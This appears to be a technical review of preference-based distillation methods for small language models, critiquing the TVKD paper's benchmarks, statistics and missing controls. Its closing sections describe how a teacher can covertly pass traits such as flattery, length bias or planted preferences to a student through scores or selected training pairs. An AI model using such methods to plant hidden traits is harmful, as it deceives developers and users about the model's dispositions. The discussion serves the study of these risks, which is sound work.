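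Zhang and colleagues paired teacher answers, as preferred, with student answers, as rejected, on about 50,000 prompts. They compared daDPO with plain DPO on the same pairs, and with a version of daDPO that uses the teacher as the only reference model (β₁ = 0). The students included two pruned copies of Vicuna-7B, which had some of their parameters removed. The table shows MT-Bench scores.

| Student | Teacher | DPO | Teacher as only reference | daDPO |
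|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, 20% pruned | Vicuna-7B | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.84 |
| Vicuna-7B, 50% pruned | Vicuna-7B | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.33 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 5.97 | 5.74 | 6.10 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.72 | 3.70 | 3.80 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-7B | 4.71 | 4.69 | 4.99 |

Value shaping's gains over plain DPO are consistent but mostly small. The largest came on 300 prompts like those in training. On these prompts, the 20% pruned Vicuna-7B still lost to its teacher more often than it won, but value shaping cut the gap to 7% of comparisons, from 31% under DPO. The 1.5B student's wins exceeded its losses by 14% of comparisons with value shaping and by 0.7% with DPO. A bigger teacher wasn't always better, since the 0.5B student did better with the 7B teacher than with a 32B one.

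TVKD and daDPO treat all the tokens in an answer alike. *CTPD* (Nguyen, Phi and colleagues, 2026) gives different parts of an answer different weights, even when the teacher and student split text into different tokens. It divides each answer into spans, the smallest pieces of text whose boundaries coincide in both tokenizations. If the teacher splits "sunlight" into "sun" and "light" and the student splits it into "sunl" and "ight", the whole word is one span. Each model's log-probability for a span is the sum of the log-probabilities it assigns to its own tokens in that span.

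The loss is DPO with the fine-tuned teacher as the reference model and a weight w_i on each span:

score(y) = β Σ_i w_i log( π(span i) / π_T(span i) )

Loss = −log σ( score(y_w) − score(y_l) )

The weights come from two more versions of the teacher, one trained with DPO and one trained with DPO on reversed labels. In the preferred answer, a span can get a weight of up to 4.5 if the first version assigns it a much higher probability than the second does, while other spans get weights as low as 0.6. In the rejected answer, the higher weights go to spans that the second version rates as more probable. The weights multiply the student's updates, so a decisive phrase can affect training more than the rest of the answer. If every weight were 1, the spans would be unnecessary, because the teacher would again contribute just one number per answer.

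Nguyen and colleagues trained on about 63,000 preference pairs and averaged scores across six academic benchmarks. With a Qwen2.5-14B teacher and a Llama-3.1-8B student, their method scored 67.4%, compared with 65.6% for DPO and 66.2% for an existing DPO variant with token weights. With a 7B teacher and a 1B student, their method scored 43.3%, compared with 41.7% for DPO and 42.6% for the variant. Taking the weights from student models instead of teachers lowered the 8B student's average to 65.9%, and using the student as the reference model lowered it to 65.3%.

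These benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, not whether people would prefer the answers. The result for the reference model seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that a teacher works poorly as the only reference across model families. The two studies used different kinds of pairs, and Zhang and colleagues didn't use span weights, so either difference could explain the conflict.

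### Does imitation conflict with the labels?

Kwon and colleagues argue that making a student imitate its teacher can work against the preference labels. For example, suppose the teacher gives a token in a rejected answer a probability of 40% and the student gives it 20%. DCKD's KL term raises the student's probability for that token, while DPO lowers the probability of the whole answer. TVKD can't create this conflict because its teacher term changes only the size of DPO's update.

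But most rejected answers contain many good tokens, and raising the probability of those tokens may be right. DCKD also did worse when Gao and colleagues removed the rejected answers. With those answers included, it beat DPO on MT-Bench in seven of eight comparisons, but in Kwon and colleagues' runs it scored below DPO. How much imitation hurts evidently depends on details of the setup.

As direct evidence of conflict, Kwon and colleagues report how often the preferred answer in a test pair received the higher reward. This happened in about 18% of pairs when they added the teacher's logits or log-probabilities to the reward, and in 30.23% when they used the soft value. Both figures are worse than guessing, as in their check of the summed shaping terms. Two other potentials, the average logit and the gap between the top two probabilities, also gave exactly 30.23%, although they measure different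 things. The measure is too hard to interpret to be strong evidence of conflict.

In TVKD, the teacher's final value acts as a second reward, so it can still conflict with the raters' preferences over whole answers. The teacher's log-probability in daDPO can conflict with them in the same way. But TVKD limits the conflict to one number per answer, whose influence a developer can control through α. The student also doesn't have to use its limited capacity to reproduce the teacher's wording.

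This limit has drawbacks. For a 500-token answer and a vocabulary of 128,000, the teacher produces 64 million probabilities. DCKD can use any of them to show the student what to write at a particular point, while TVKD reduces them all to a single number. The teacher's disagreement with a label can also be useful, since a teacher that has learned from thousands of pairs may be right where one label is wrong. ADPA's results support a narrower version of the argument, that a small student gains more from imitating what preference training changed in the teacher than from imitating everything else.

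### Fixed pairs or new answers

Much recent work on preference training compares training on a fixed dataset with training on answers the student generates as it learns. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains why new answers help. Its theory depends on coverage, meaning how well the sampled answers represent those the best policy would give. A fixed dataset's coverage doesn't change, but if the student generates new pairs after each update, its answers move closer to the best policy's, so the next batch is more informative.

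In a simplified model with a reliable annotator, the number of pairs needed to reach an error of ε is proportional to log(1/ε) with new answers and to 1/ε² with a fixed dataset. For ε = 0.01, these factors are about 5 and 10,000. TVKD uses a fixed dataset, so the teacher's values can add information about each pair but can't add answers that the dataset lacks. Kim and colleagues also extend reward-model distillation to new answers. In their experiments, this version and on-policy DPO both beat their fixed-data counterparts.

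However, new answers may not explain the whole gap. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) studied iterative DPO in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. This method trains a separate preference model, uses it to label the student's new answers, and repeats the process. In a controlled test, a 7B reward model stood in for human preferences, and the students had 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Iterative DPO beat ordinary DPO, although both began with the same labelled data. The separate preference model also estimated the true preference probabilities more accurately than the DPO policy did.

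They therefore train a preference model once and use its probability p as a soft label on the existing pairs. In its basic form the loss is

Loss = −p log σ( margin ) − (1 − p) log σ( −margin )

As with raters who disagree, the best margin is the log-odds of p, which is finite unless p is 0 or 1. The full method mixes p with the original label, in case the preference model is wrong. This method performed about as well as iterative DPO with about 42% less training time. Like Kwon and colleagues' TVKD, it aims to show the student how much better one answer is, but its preference model learns this directly from the labels.

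### Choosing a method

The table lists what each method drives the student towards and what it needs.

| Method | Student's target | Needed from the teacher | New answers | Shared vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVKD | Labels plus the teacher's final value | Logits at the end of each answer | None | No |
| DCKD | The teacher's next-token distribution | Probabilities at every position | None | Yes |
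| ADPA | Tokens that DPO made more likely | Probabilities at every position, before and after DPO | One per prompt, from the student | Yes |
| Reward-model distillation | Reward gaps | One score per answer from a reward model | None | No |
| Soft labels | Estimated preference probabilities | One probability per pair from a preference model | None | No |
| Teacher answers preferred | The teacher's policy, exaggerated at small β | Text only | From the teacher and a source of rejected answers | No |
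| daDPO | Labels plus the teacher's log-probability | Probability of each whole answer | From teacher and student, as tested | No |
| CTPD | Labels, with more weight on decisive spans | Span probabilities from three versions of the teacher | None | No |

If the teacher is closed, the student has to train on its text, and Cai and colleagues' results support taking the rejected answers from a small model, at least for code and mathematics. When teacher and student share a vocabulary and there is enough compute for two stages, ADPA+ gives the most consistent results for small students. If the vocabularies differ, CTPD provides the most detailed guidance, but it requires training two extra versions of the teacher.

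TVKD suits a developer with labelled pairs, an open teacher and little compute. The teacher needn't share the student's tokenizer, and Kwon and colleagues trained a Llama student with a Mistral teacher. But daDPO's loss would also suit this developer, since it doesn't require the preferred answer to come from the teacher, and its offset has a clear meaning. Kwon and colleagues didn't compare the two. Because the losses differ only in the offset, a developer could compare them by changing one stored number per pair and retuning its weight.

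## What the experiments show about gains

Kwon and colleagues tested TVKD in five combinations of teacher, student and dataset, and in all five the student scored higher than one trained with plain DPO. Most of the differences are small, and the scores are single numbers without error bars. The paper also lacks the control experiments that would show whether the teacher's value estimates produced the gains.

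### The main comparison

In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B taught Llama-3.2-1B. Kwon and colleagues trained separate students on DPO-MIX-7K and HelpSteer2, leaving out HelpSteer2 pairs whose two answers had the same helpfulness rating. They used four measures:

- the average score that a separate reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, gives to answers on test prompts from the same dataset
- MT-Bench in a single-turn version, with GPT-4o mini grading the answers
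- AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o mini compares each model's answers with those of an ADPA student, so that ADPA scores 50% by definition
- average accuracy on six academic tests from the Open LLM Leaderboard

Each cell in the table gives the result for DPO-MIX-7K first and HelpSteer2 second.

| Model | Reward model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (%) | Leaderboard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before preference training | −1.55 / −1.78 | 3.56 / 3.43 | 43.6 / 45.5 | 40.2 / 41.1 |
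| DPO | −1.41 / −1.22 | 3.70 / 3.77 | 47.0 / 44.5 | 35.5 / 41.2 |
| SimPO | −1.22 / −1.37 | 3.65 / 3.75 | 46.1 / 50.0 | 41.5 / 41.3 |
| DCKD | −1.60 / −1.46 | 3.55 / 3.51 | 36.8 / 50.0 | 41.3 / 41.1 |
| ADPA | −1.21 / −1.43 | 3.73 / 3.57 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 40.3 / 41.3 |
| TVKD | −1.15 / −1.18 | 3.97 / 3.98 | 52.2 / 54.9 | 41.6 / 41.4 |
| DPO teacher | −0.77 / −0.88 | 5.74 / 5.63 | 73.1 / 72.9 | 53.4 / 57.9 |

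TVKD had the highest student score on every measure and also beat seven methods that the table leaves out. On DPO-MIX-7K, it closed 13% of the gap between the DPO student and the teacher on MT-Bench, 20% on AlpacaEval and 41% on the reward model. On HelpSteer2, it closed 11%, 36% and 12%, in the same order. TVKD's largest gain over DPO on the reward model was 0.26. If the reward model's scores follow the Bradley-Terry model, this means a TVKD answer would beat a DPO answer about 56% of the time.

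The comparison with ADPA is less secure than the one with DPO. Kwon and colleagues ran all the competing methods themselves and found that ADPA beat DPO by only 0.03 on MT-Bench with DPO-MIX-7K. In the original ADPA experiments, the margin was 0.48 with the same student and dataset. Kwon and colleagues also left out ADPA+, the two-stage version that had done best in those experiments.

They repeated the comparison on DPO-MIX-7K with three other pairs of models, using only methods that don't need newly generated answers. The next table gives MT-Bench scores, with reward-model scores in brackets.

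| Teacher | Student | DPO | SimPO | DCKD | TVKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Danube3-500M | 3.21 (−3.03) | 2.96 (−2.91) | 2.84 (−2.08) | 3.22 (−1.99) |
| Mistral-7B | Llama-3.2-1B | 3.28 (−1.61) | 3.32 (−1.55) | 3.07 (−1.72) | 3.38 (−1.36) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | 5.08 (−1.10) | 4.90 (−1.12) | 4.86 (−1.25) | 5.19 (−1.05) |

The MT-Bench gains over DPO are smaller here, at 0.01, 0.10 and 0.11. Over all five combinations they average 0.14.

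### How large a difference must be

MT-Bench has only 80 questions. In *SimPO* (2024), Meng, Xia and Chen found that the benchmark separates preference-training methods poorly, and they warned that small differences may be random. In one of their experiments, SimPO beat DPO by 6.4 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2. On MT-Bench, the same two models differed by 0.1 when GPT-4 Turbo graded the answers and scored the same when GPT-4 graded them.

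*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured this noise by splitting the variation in about 350,000 grades into parts due to the systems, the questions, the judges and the interactions between them. With one judge and 80 MT-Bench questions, two systems have to differ by 0.54 on a 0–5 scale, or 0.97 on MT-Bench's own 1–10 scale, before the difference is detectable at the usual 95% level. TVKD's gain of 0.27 is little more than a quarter of that. Gains below the threshold are normal for the field, and all 17 published MT-Bench improvements that Anand collected fell below it.

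Much of the threshold comes from differences between judges, since some judges favour systems that others don't. More questions can't reduce that part. But someone who only wants to know which student GPT-4o mini prefers can leave it out, and Anand's figures allow a rough estimate of what remains. The threshold is 0.63 with 30 questions and 0.54 with 80. Its square is a constant plus a term that shrinks in proportion to the number of questions, n:

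threshold² ≈ 0.23 + 5.1/n

With 80 questions, the second term alone gives a threshold of 0.25, or about 0.45 on the 1–10 scale. The gain of 0.27 is still below the 0.45 threshold, and detecting it would take about 225 questions. If the result also has to hold for other judges, adding questions never lowers the threshold below about 0.86.

These numbers may be somewhat too strict for TVKD. They come from a generic grading rubric, and at 30 questions MT-Bench's own grading instructions lowered the threshold by about a tenth. Anand's systems also differed more from one another than two students with the same starting point, whose scores probably rise and fall together on easy and hard questions. To check, one can subtract the two students' scores question by question and compute the standard error of the average difference, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) and *Adding Error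 Bars to Evals* (2024) both recommend. With 80 questions, an average difference of 0.27 passes the 95% test only if the per-question differences have a standard deviation below 1.23. Kwon and colleagues could compute that standard deviation from grades they already have.

On AlpacaEval, TVKD's lead over ADPA is 2.2 points on one dataset and 4.9 on HelpSteer2. Its lead over DPO, with ADPA as the common opponent, is 5.2 and 10.4 points. Although choosing the better of two answers is easier for a judge than grading one, Anand's threshold for a difference in win rates is still 9.8 points with one judge, and only the gain over DPO on HelpSteer2 exceeds it. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, so the margin from the random choice of instructions alone is about 3.5 points for a win rate near 50%. TVKD's lead over ADPA on HelpSteer2 also exceeds that smaller margin. But judges in Anand's tests favoured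 whichever system came first, by 8.6 points on average, and Kwon and colleagues don't say whether they balanced the order.

None of these thresholds includes the variation between training runs, which the paper doesn't measure, though its tables give some indication of it. DPO and SimPO don't use a teacher, so their results for Llama-3.2-1B on DPO-MIX-7K should be the same whichever teacher TVKD uses. Yet DPO scores 3.70 on MT-Bench in the main comparison and 3.28 in the comparison with a Mistral teacher, and SimPO scores 3.65 and 3.32. The paper doesn't explain these differences, which could come from different random seeds or an unreported change in the setup. Whatever the cause, DPO's score changed by 0.42 on the same data, which is more than TVKD's largest gain over DPO.

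The best evidence for TVKD is that it beat DPO on MT-Bench in all five cases. If TVKD made no difference, the probability of that would be 1 in 32. This calculation assumes that both methods had the same chance to do well.

### Tuning and the choice of checkpoint

Kwon and colleagues tried six values of α, and the reward-model and MT-Bench scores both peaked at 0.7. Results changed little over a wide range of β. (A higher temperature makes the value function flatter, not sharper as they state.) They give no hyperparameter search ranges for DPO or any other competing method. This could matter a good deal, since Meng and colleagues found in *SimPO* that tuning was crucial for every method they tested, including DPO.

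The paper also doesn't report which score was used to choose the final α and β. If it was MT-Bench, some of the gain comes from picking the highest of several noisy scores. If six equally good students differed only by the single-judge noise estimated above, the best would score about 0.2 above their average. Students trained with neighbouring values of α probably answer more alike than this assumes, so the real effect would be smaller, but the whole gain is only 0.27.

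Kwon and colleagues chose checkpoints using the same reward model that later serves as one of the four measures. Although the selection prompts differed from the test prompts, this method favours checkpoints that score well on that particular reward model, including through any quirks in its scoring. The reward-model scores are therefore weaker evidence than the other three measures.

The reward model and MT-Bench gave very different results for Danube3-500M. TVKD raised the reward-model score by 1.04 over DPO, the largest gain in the paper, but raised the MT-Bench score by only 0.01. DCKD raised the reward-model score by 0.95 and lowered the MT-Bench score by 0.37.

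### Errors and oddities in the tables

Some claims in the text don't match the tables. Kwon and colleagues put TVKD's MT-Bench lead over ADPA on DPO-MIX-7K at 0.29, but the scores differ by 0.24. They report a gain of 0.3 for Danube3-500M, which is roughly TVKD's lead over SimPO (0.26), but its lead over DPO is 0.01. The HelpSteer2 student's reward-model score is −1.21 in an appendix and −1.18 in the main table.

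The leaderboard results call for more caution. Most of TVKD's apparent 6.1-point lead over DPO on DPO-MIX-7K comes from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The DPO student scored 0.6% on it, while every other student scored between 28% and 30%. In the same table, the two 8-billion-parameter teachers scored 4.2% and 4.5%, although the teacher trained on HelpSteer2 scored 30.3%. A scoring fault seems a more likely explanation for the three low scores than a real drop in performance.

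Without TruthfulQA, the averages are 42.5% for DPO, 43.95% for TVKD and 43.99% for SimPO. Most of the remaining gap between DPO and TVKD comes from ARC-easy, a set of school science questions, where DPO scored 59.0% and TVKD 64.6%. That difference is also doubtful, because the student before preference training scored 59.0% on ARC-easy in the table for DPO-MIX-7K and 65.0% in the table for HelpSteer2, though it should be the same model in both. On HelpSteer2, where the results show no obvious errors, TVKD leads DPO by 0.1 points. So the leaderboard results are not good evidence that TVKD improves or harms knowledge or reasoning.

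### Accuracy below guessing

The 25.8% accuracy of the summed shaping terms doesn't seem to result from a stricter definition of accuracy. For the related comparison of teacher signals, Kwon and colleagues cite the definition in *SimPO*, under which random guessing would score 50%.

A result this low can't be bad luck, because guessing on as few as 500 pairs would nearly always score between 45% and 55%. Read literally, the figure means that the shaping term is informative but has the wrong sign, since choosing the answer with the lower total would be right about 74% of the time. Log-probabilities scored 19.56%, so choosing the answer with the lower log-probability would be right about 80% of the time. A preference for long answers, which have lower log-probabilities, doesn't seem to explain this, since dividing by length only moved the score to 19.72%.

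The soft value, the average logit and the gap between the teacher's two most likely tokens all scored exactly 30.23%, which is even stranger. Two other signals scored 18.29% and 18.31%. If all five were tested on the same pairs, a difference that small requires more than 3,300 of them, because in a smaller set a single pair would change the result by more than 0.03 points. With that many pairs, three different signals are very unlikely to tie. The tie doesn't seem to come from the teacher's terms cancelling out of the calculation, as they do when the terminal potential is zero, because then the probability of the most likely token should also have scored 30.23%, and it scored 28.86%.

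The most likely explanation seems to be an error in calculating or copying the numbers, but nobody outside the group can check without the code. Until someone does, these accuracies aren't evidence that the value agrees with human preferences or that it opposes them. Even a correct accuracy would be an imperfect guide to a student's quality. In *SimPO*, increasing the constant offset kept raising accuracy, while the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell.

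### Does the choice of signal matter?

The paper's closest thing to a controlled experiment is its comparison of signals. Kwon and colleagues replaced the soft value with five alternatives and compared the student trained with each one to the TVKD student on AlpacaEval.

| Signal from the teacher | MT-Bench | Win rate against TVKD |
|---|---|---|
| Soft value | 3.97 | 50.0% |
| Gap between the two likeliest tokens | 3.90 | 48.8% |
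| Probability of the likeliest token | 3.79 | 36.1% |
| Logit of each chosen token | 3.61 | 37.2% |
| Average logit | 3.45 | 49.4% |
| Log-probability of each chosen token | 3.43 | 32.5% |

The average logit nearly tied with TVKD on AlpacaEval but did worse on MT-Bench than no preference training (3.56). Three other signals scored 13 to 18 points below the soft value on AlpacaEval, more than Anand's threshold. For the two signals based on chosen tokens, the cause may be their scale. If the logits are around 20 and one answer is 20 tokens longer than the other, their summed logits differ by about 400. With α = 0.7, the offset is 280, so the pair starts with a weight of practically zero or one. The paper says that this comparison used the same setting as the main experiment and doesn't mention a separate α for each signal. A fair test would retune α or rescale the signals first.

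The probability of the most likely token did badly, and scale can't explain why. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so at α = 0.7 its offset stays between −0.7 and 0.7. The gap in probability between the two most likely tokens has the same offset limits and did almost as well as the soft value. If that result is sound, small offsets are enough for whatever benefit TVKD brings, and a developer wouldn't need the teacher's raw logits.

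### The missing controls

More than a year after the paper appeared, TVKD seems to have no published replication, and no later work appears to use it as a baseline. The preprint's only version, from September 2025, lists no correction. The conference slides repeat the main claims without adding error bars. Four further experiments, each changing only the offset in training, would best show where the gains come from.

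| Control | Offset for each pair | If the student does as well as with TVKD |
|---|---|---|
| Zero terminal potential | Zero | The gain comes from some other part of the recipe |
| Constant offset | The average TVKD offset | Differences between pairs don't matter |
| Shuffled offset | The TVKD offset of another pair, chosen at random | The value adds nothing specific to a pair |
| Reward-model offset | The gap in reward-model scores, rescaled | The value is as useful as a trained reward model |

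The first control, setting α to 0, is the easiest to run, but the sweep over α started at 0.1. It matters because TVKD and the DPO baseline may differ in more than the teacher's term. If the experiments used the simplified loss, a zero offset would turn it into DPO without a reference model. The best β for TVKD was 2, while the only β the paper gives for DPO is the teacher's 0.05. If the DPO student also used 0.05, the two students' training differed substantially even apart from the teacher's term.

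A constant offset contains no information about any pair, but it can change the results considerably. When Meng and colleagues removed the constant from *SimPO*, one Mistral model's AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 21.5% to 16.8%, and its MT-Bench score fell by 0.4 with either judge. That is more than TVKD's gain over DPO. For another Mistral model, the constant made almost no difference. These results may not carry over to DPO because SimPO also divides by answer length, but they show why the control is needed.

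Differences between pairs can matter as well. Sun and colleagues ran the comparison that TVKD lacks by replacing SimPO's constant with a separate offset for each pair. This raised a Mistral-7B model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 6.5 points. They also show that varying the offset works approximately like label smoothing, which softens the labels to make the model less confident. Uninformative offsets might therefore help a little just by varying. Shuffling TVKD's offsets across pairs would reveal this, because it keeps their average and spread but breaks their connection to the answers.

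A stricter version would shuffle offsets only among pairs with a similar difference in length. If the student then did as well as it does with TVKD, the teacher's value might mainly be a measure of length. Judges tend to reward long answers. Anand found that length accounts for 13% to 17% of the variation between systems on the public benchmarks. Kwon and colleagues don't report how long their students' answers are.

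The last control compares the teacher's value as a measure of quality with the obvious alternative, a reward model's score. It amounts to the offset method of Amini and colleagues. Rescaling the scores to the same average and spread as TVKD's offsets would help the comparison reflect the information in the scores instead of their size. The reward model used for the offsets shouldn't also be used to choose the checkpoints or grade the results.

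MT-Bench is too small to separate these students. A better test would compare each control's responses directly with TVKD's on new prompts, showing the judge each pair in both orders. With a fixed judge, detecting a win rate of 52% takes about 2,400 prompts. A second judge would help to show that the result doesn't depend on the choice of judge. Five random seeds for TVKD and for each control make 25 training runs. Kwon and colleagues report that TVKD takes three hours to train on four consumer graphics cards. At that rate, all 25 runs would take about three days, plus the time for tuning.

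## How a teacher's biases can reach the student

Kwon and colleagues measured the quality of their students' answers but did not check which habits the students took from the teacher. Habits could pass through the teacher's final value, because α times the difference in that value between the two answers shifts the student's target margin away from the log-odds of the labels. If the value tends to be higher after answers that are long, flatter the user or agree with the user, TVKD rewards the student for writing such answers, in proportion to α.

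Researchers have deliberately used offsets to produce this effect. Park and colleagues tied the offset to answer length and got much shorter answers, and Zhou and colleagues used a harmlessness reward as the offset to make models safer. It is still unknown which traits, if any, raise a teacher's soft value.

### A small bias towards long answers

Suppose the teacher's value at the end of an answer rises by 0.01 with each extra token, other things being equal. If 70% of raters prefer a short answer to a longer one, the log-odds in favour of the short answer are 0.85. With α = 0.7, each extra token adds 0.007 to the student's target margin for the long answer, so the two effects cancel when it is 121 tokens longer. If it is 200 tokens longer, the student's target is a 63% preference for the long answer, even though most raters preferred the short one.

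The table gives the length difference, in tokens, at which the teacher's bias outweighs the raters.

| Raters who prefer the short answer | α = 0.1 | α = 0.7 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 405 | 58 | 27 |
| 70% | 847 | 121 | 56 |
| 90% | 2,197 | 314 | 146 |

If the teacher's values stay fixed, the student's β doesn't change these lengths, but a smaller β lets the same bias shift the student's writing more.

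The bias also reaches the student when each pair has only one label. Suppose the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer in half of the pairs and 100 tokens shorter in the other half. Plain DPO starts with a weight of 0.5 on every pair, so the pushes towards longer and shorter answers cancel. With the biased teacher and α = 0.7, the starting weights are 0.67 for pairs that favour the longer answer and 0.33 for the rest. This gives the student a net push towards longer answers, even though the labels favour neither length overall.

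All of this depends on differences within pairs. If both answers have the same tone, the teacher's reaction to tone cancels from the offset.

### What Kwon and colleagues measured

Only one measurement in the TVKD paper directly concerns whether the student takes on the teacher's values. Kwon and colleagues compared each student's value function with the DPO teacher's on the preferred answers in the training set. They report a KL divergence of 1.245 for the DPO student and 1.202 for the TVKD student, and conclude that TVKD implicitly passes on the teacher's reward modelling.

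The 3.5% difference comes from one student of each kind and has no error bars. Both students had trained on the answers used to compare them, so the comparison doesn't show what happens on new text. It's also unclear what the number means, because KL divergence compares probability distributions, a state value is a single number, and the paper doesn't explain how one was turned into the other. Even if the difference is real, any student that got better at the task might move closer to a stronger model's values without copying its quirks.

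The paper has no test for inherited bias. Its appendix compares students of three differently trained teachers, but only on quality scores.

### Which traits might raise the value

A teacher trained with DPO may have learned surface features of good answers along with their quality. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of getting a reward from the same language model. An explicit reward model adds an output that turns the network's internal representation of the whole answer into a score. An implicit reward model uses DPO's log-ratio to the reference model. The researchers trained both kinds on the same preference pairs with the same loss, starting from six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and measured how often each gave the preferred answer the higher reward.

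| Test answers | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The implicit models did worse than the explicit ones on familiar material and on new wordings of it, but better on new subjects. In a simpler experiment, the preferred answers agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed, with four fixed wordings for each. Both kinds of model learned these perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models still always ranked the answers correctly, but the implicit ones did so about 2% of the time. Razin and colleagues explain this by showing that training an implicit model to favour one wording can lower the reward for another wording with the same meaning.

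These results apply directly to an offset computed from the teacher's DPO log-ratios. They apply less clearly to TVKD's soft value, which comes from the internal representation at a single position, much like an explicit reward, but which nobody trained to measure quality. The traits that raise it could therefore be quite different from those in the teacher's own writing. For example, flattery might raise the value even if the teacher itself writes in a neutral tone.

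The student also trains with a DPO-style loss, so it may learn surface features in the same way. If the teacher's value estimates favour agreement with the user, the student could pick up a few agreeable phrases from the training pairs without becoming more agreeable in general. A test that only checks for those phrases would overstate the inherited bias, and one with very different wording could miss it.

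### How much passes from teacher to student

Even for methods in which the student copies the teacher's probabilities or text, the evidence is mixed.

Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, studied students that learn from the teacher's full next-token distributions. They call it teacher hacking when the student keeps getting closer to the teacher while moving away from the behaviour the teacher was meant to represent. To measure this, they used a 3-billion-parameter model as the ground truth. They fine-tuned smaller teachers and students on some of its answers, then trained the students to imitate the teachers.

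When the student trained for 50 passes over a fixed set of teacher answers, its distance from the teacher kept falling, but its distance from the 3-billion-parameter model fell and then rose. This rise didn't appear in the first one to three passes, or when the teacher or student wrote new answers throughout training. It was worse when the researchers used a fifth as many prompts with five answers each.

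TVKD also uses a small, fixed dataset, but its student doesn't imitate the teacher's distributions, so longer training could well have a different effect. With one label per pair, the margins keep growing during training while the offset stays fixed, which could even make the teacher's bias relatively less important.

A student can also pick up a trait from text that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes their experiments, in which a teacher instructed to love cats continues sequences of random numbers. The researchers filter out anything except numbers and fine-tune a student on these sequences, and the student sometimes starts naming cats as its favourite animal.

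Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. It depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, and disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. It also depended on how many weights were added and on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. In one case, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt from training, but in only 13% with no system prompt. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports a meaningful transfer in one of four models tested.

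A TVKD student never sees text written by the teacher, so it cannot pick up the teacher's biases that way. Labels and scores can also carry biases, though less than text can, and several experiments have tested how much.

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared text with labels as ways for a teacher's bias to reach a student. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 each answer 30,000 prompts, fine-tuned one copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers, and had both large models judge the two students against each other. The leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' rates for that student. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's rate is 20% higher than that.

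The average score was 23.6% when the students trained on text written by the large models. It was 5.2% when the large models only chose between two existing answers and the students trained on those choices with DPO. So labels passed on something the judges favored, but much less than text did. The effect of the TVKD offset should be weaker still, because the labels come from elsewhere and the teacher only adjusts how much each pair counts. The comparison between text and labels covers only one pair of large models, and with GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 there was almost no leakage even through text. In the text experiments, leakage was highest in small students, which are the kind TVKD is designed to train.

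Choosing which pairs to train on can also pass on a trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues that scores ordinary preference pairs using a system prompt describing the trait. Each pair's score is how much the system prompt increases the teacher's preference for the preferred answer over the rejected one, and the scores are used to select pairs. The selected pairs look unrelated to the trait, but students trained on them with DPO show it, even when the student and teacher are different models. In the 2026 paper's replication, students trained on the selected pairs showed more of the trait than students trained on randomly chosen pairs.

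This is the closest case to TVKD, since both methods take one number per pair from a teacher and then train with a DPO loss on existing answers. TVKD keeps every pair, but its offsets act as weights. A pair with d = +2 eventually counts about 16 times as much as one with d = −2 when α = 0.7, and 1.5 times as much when α = 0.1. If a teacher's value rises with some trait, TVKD would therefore mildly select for that trait. It would do so less efficiently, because the selection score isolates the trait by comparing the same teacher with and without the system prompt, while d also includes everything else that affects the teacher's logits.

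In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether one score per answer is enough to pass a judge's bias to a student. The students, with about 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, wrote lists of numbers or invented words. The judge, a copy of the student's starting model with a planted preference for some animal, scored each list, and the students trained on these scores with reinforcement learning for 80 steps. Every run had a matching run whose judge preferred a different animal, so subtracting one result from the other removed whatever the two judges had in common.

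Of 48 combinations of student, judge, kind of list and pair of animals, 17 showed a statistically reliable shift towards the judge's animal. In two of these combinations, the researchers removed only the part of the score on which the two judges differed, which made up a few per cent of the score's variance, and the shift disappeared.

The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%. When full answers were sampled in twelve combinations, the students named the judge's animal more often in only two, which could be chance. With judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, six of twelve combinations showed a reliable shift at the end of training, but two of those six shifted in the opposite direction.

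Kim and Choi detected no reliable transfer when the judge came from another model family or had 8 billion parameters, even in the student's own family. TVKD's published experiments used teachers with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so this result is reassuring about traits that leave no visible trace in the answers. The student could still learn the teacher's biases about length, tone or agreement with the user, because the answers in ordinary preference pairs visibly differ in these traits and learning them doesn't require any hidden similarity to the teacher.

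### What limits the shift

One reason not to worry much about inherited bias is that TVKD takes only one number per preference pair from the teacher. A complicated trait, such as a particular style of humour, would be hard to pass on that way.

A simple bias would be easier for the student to learn. Suppose the correlation between d and the difference in length is 0.1, so that length explains 1% of the variation in d. Over 7,000 pairs, that correlation is more than eight standard errors from zero. Because the bias is consistent, its effect adds up during training, while most of the noise averages out.

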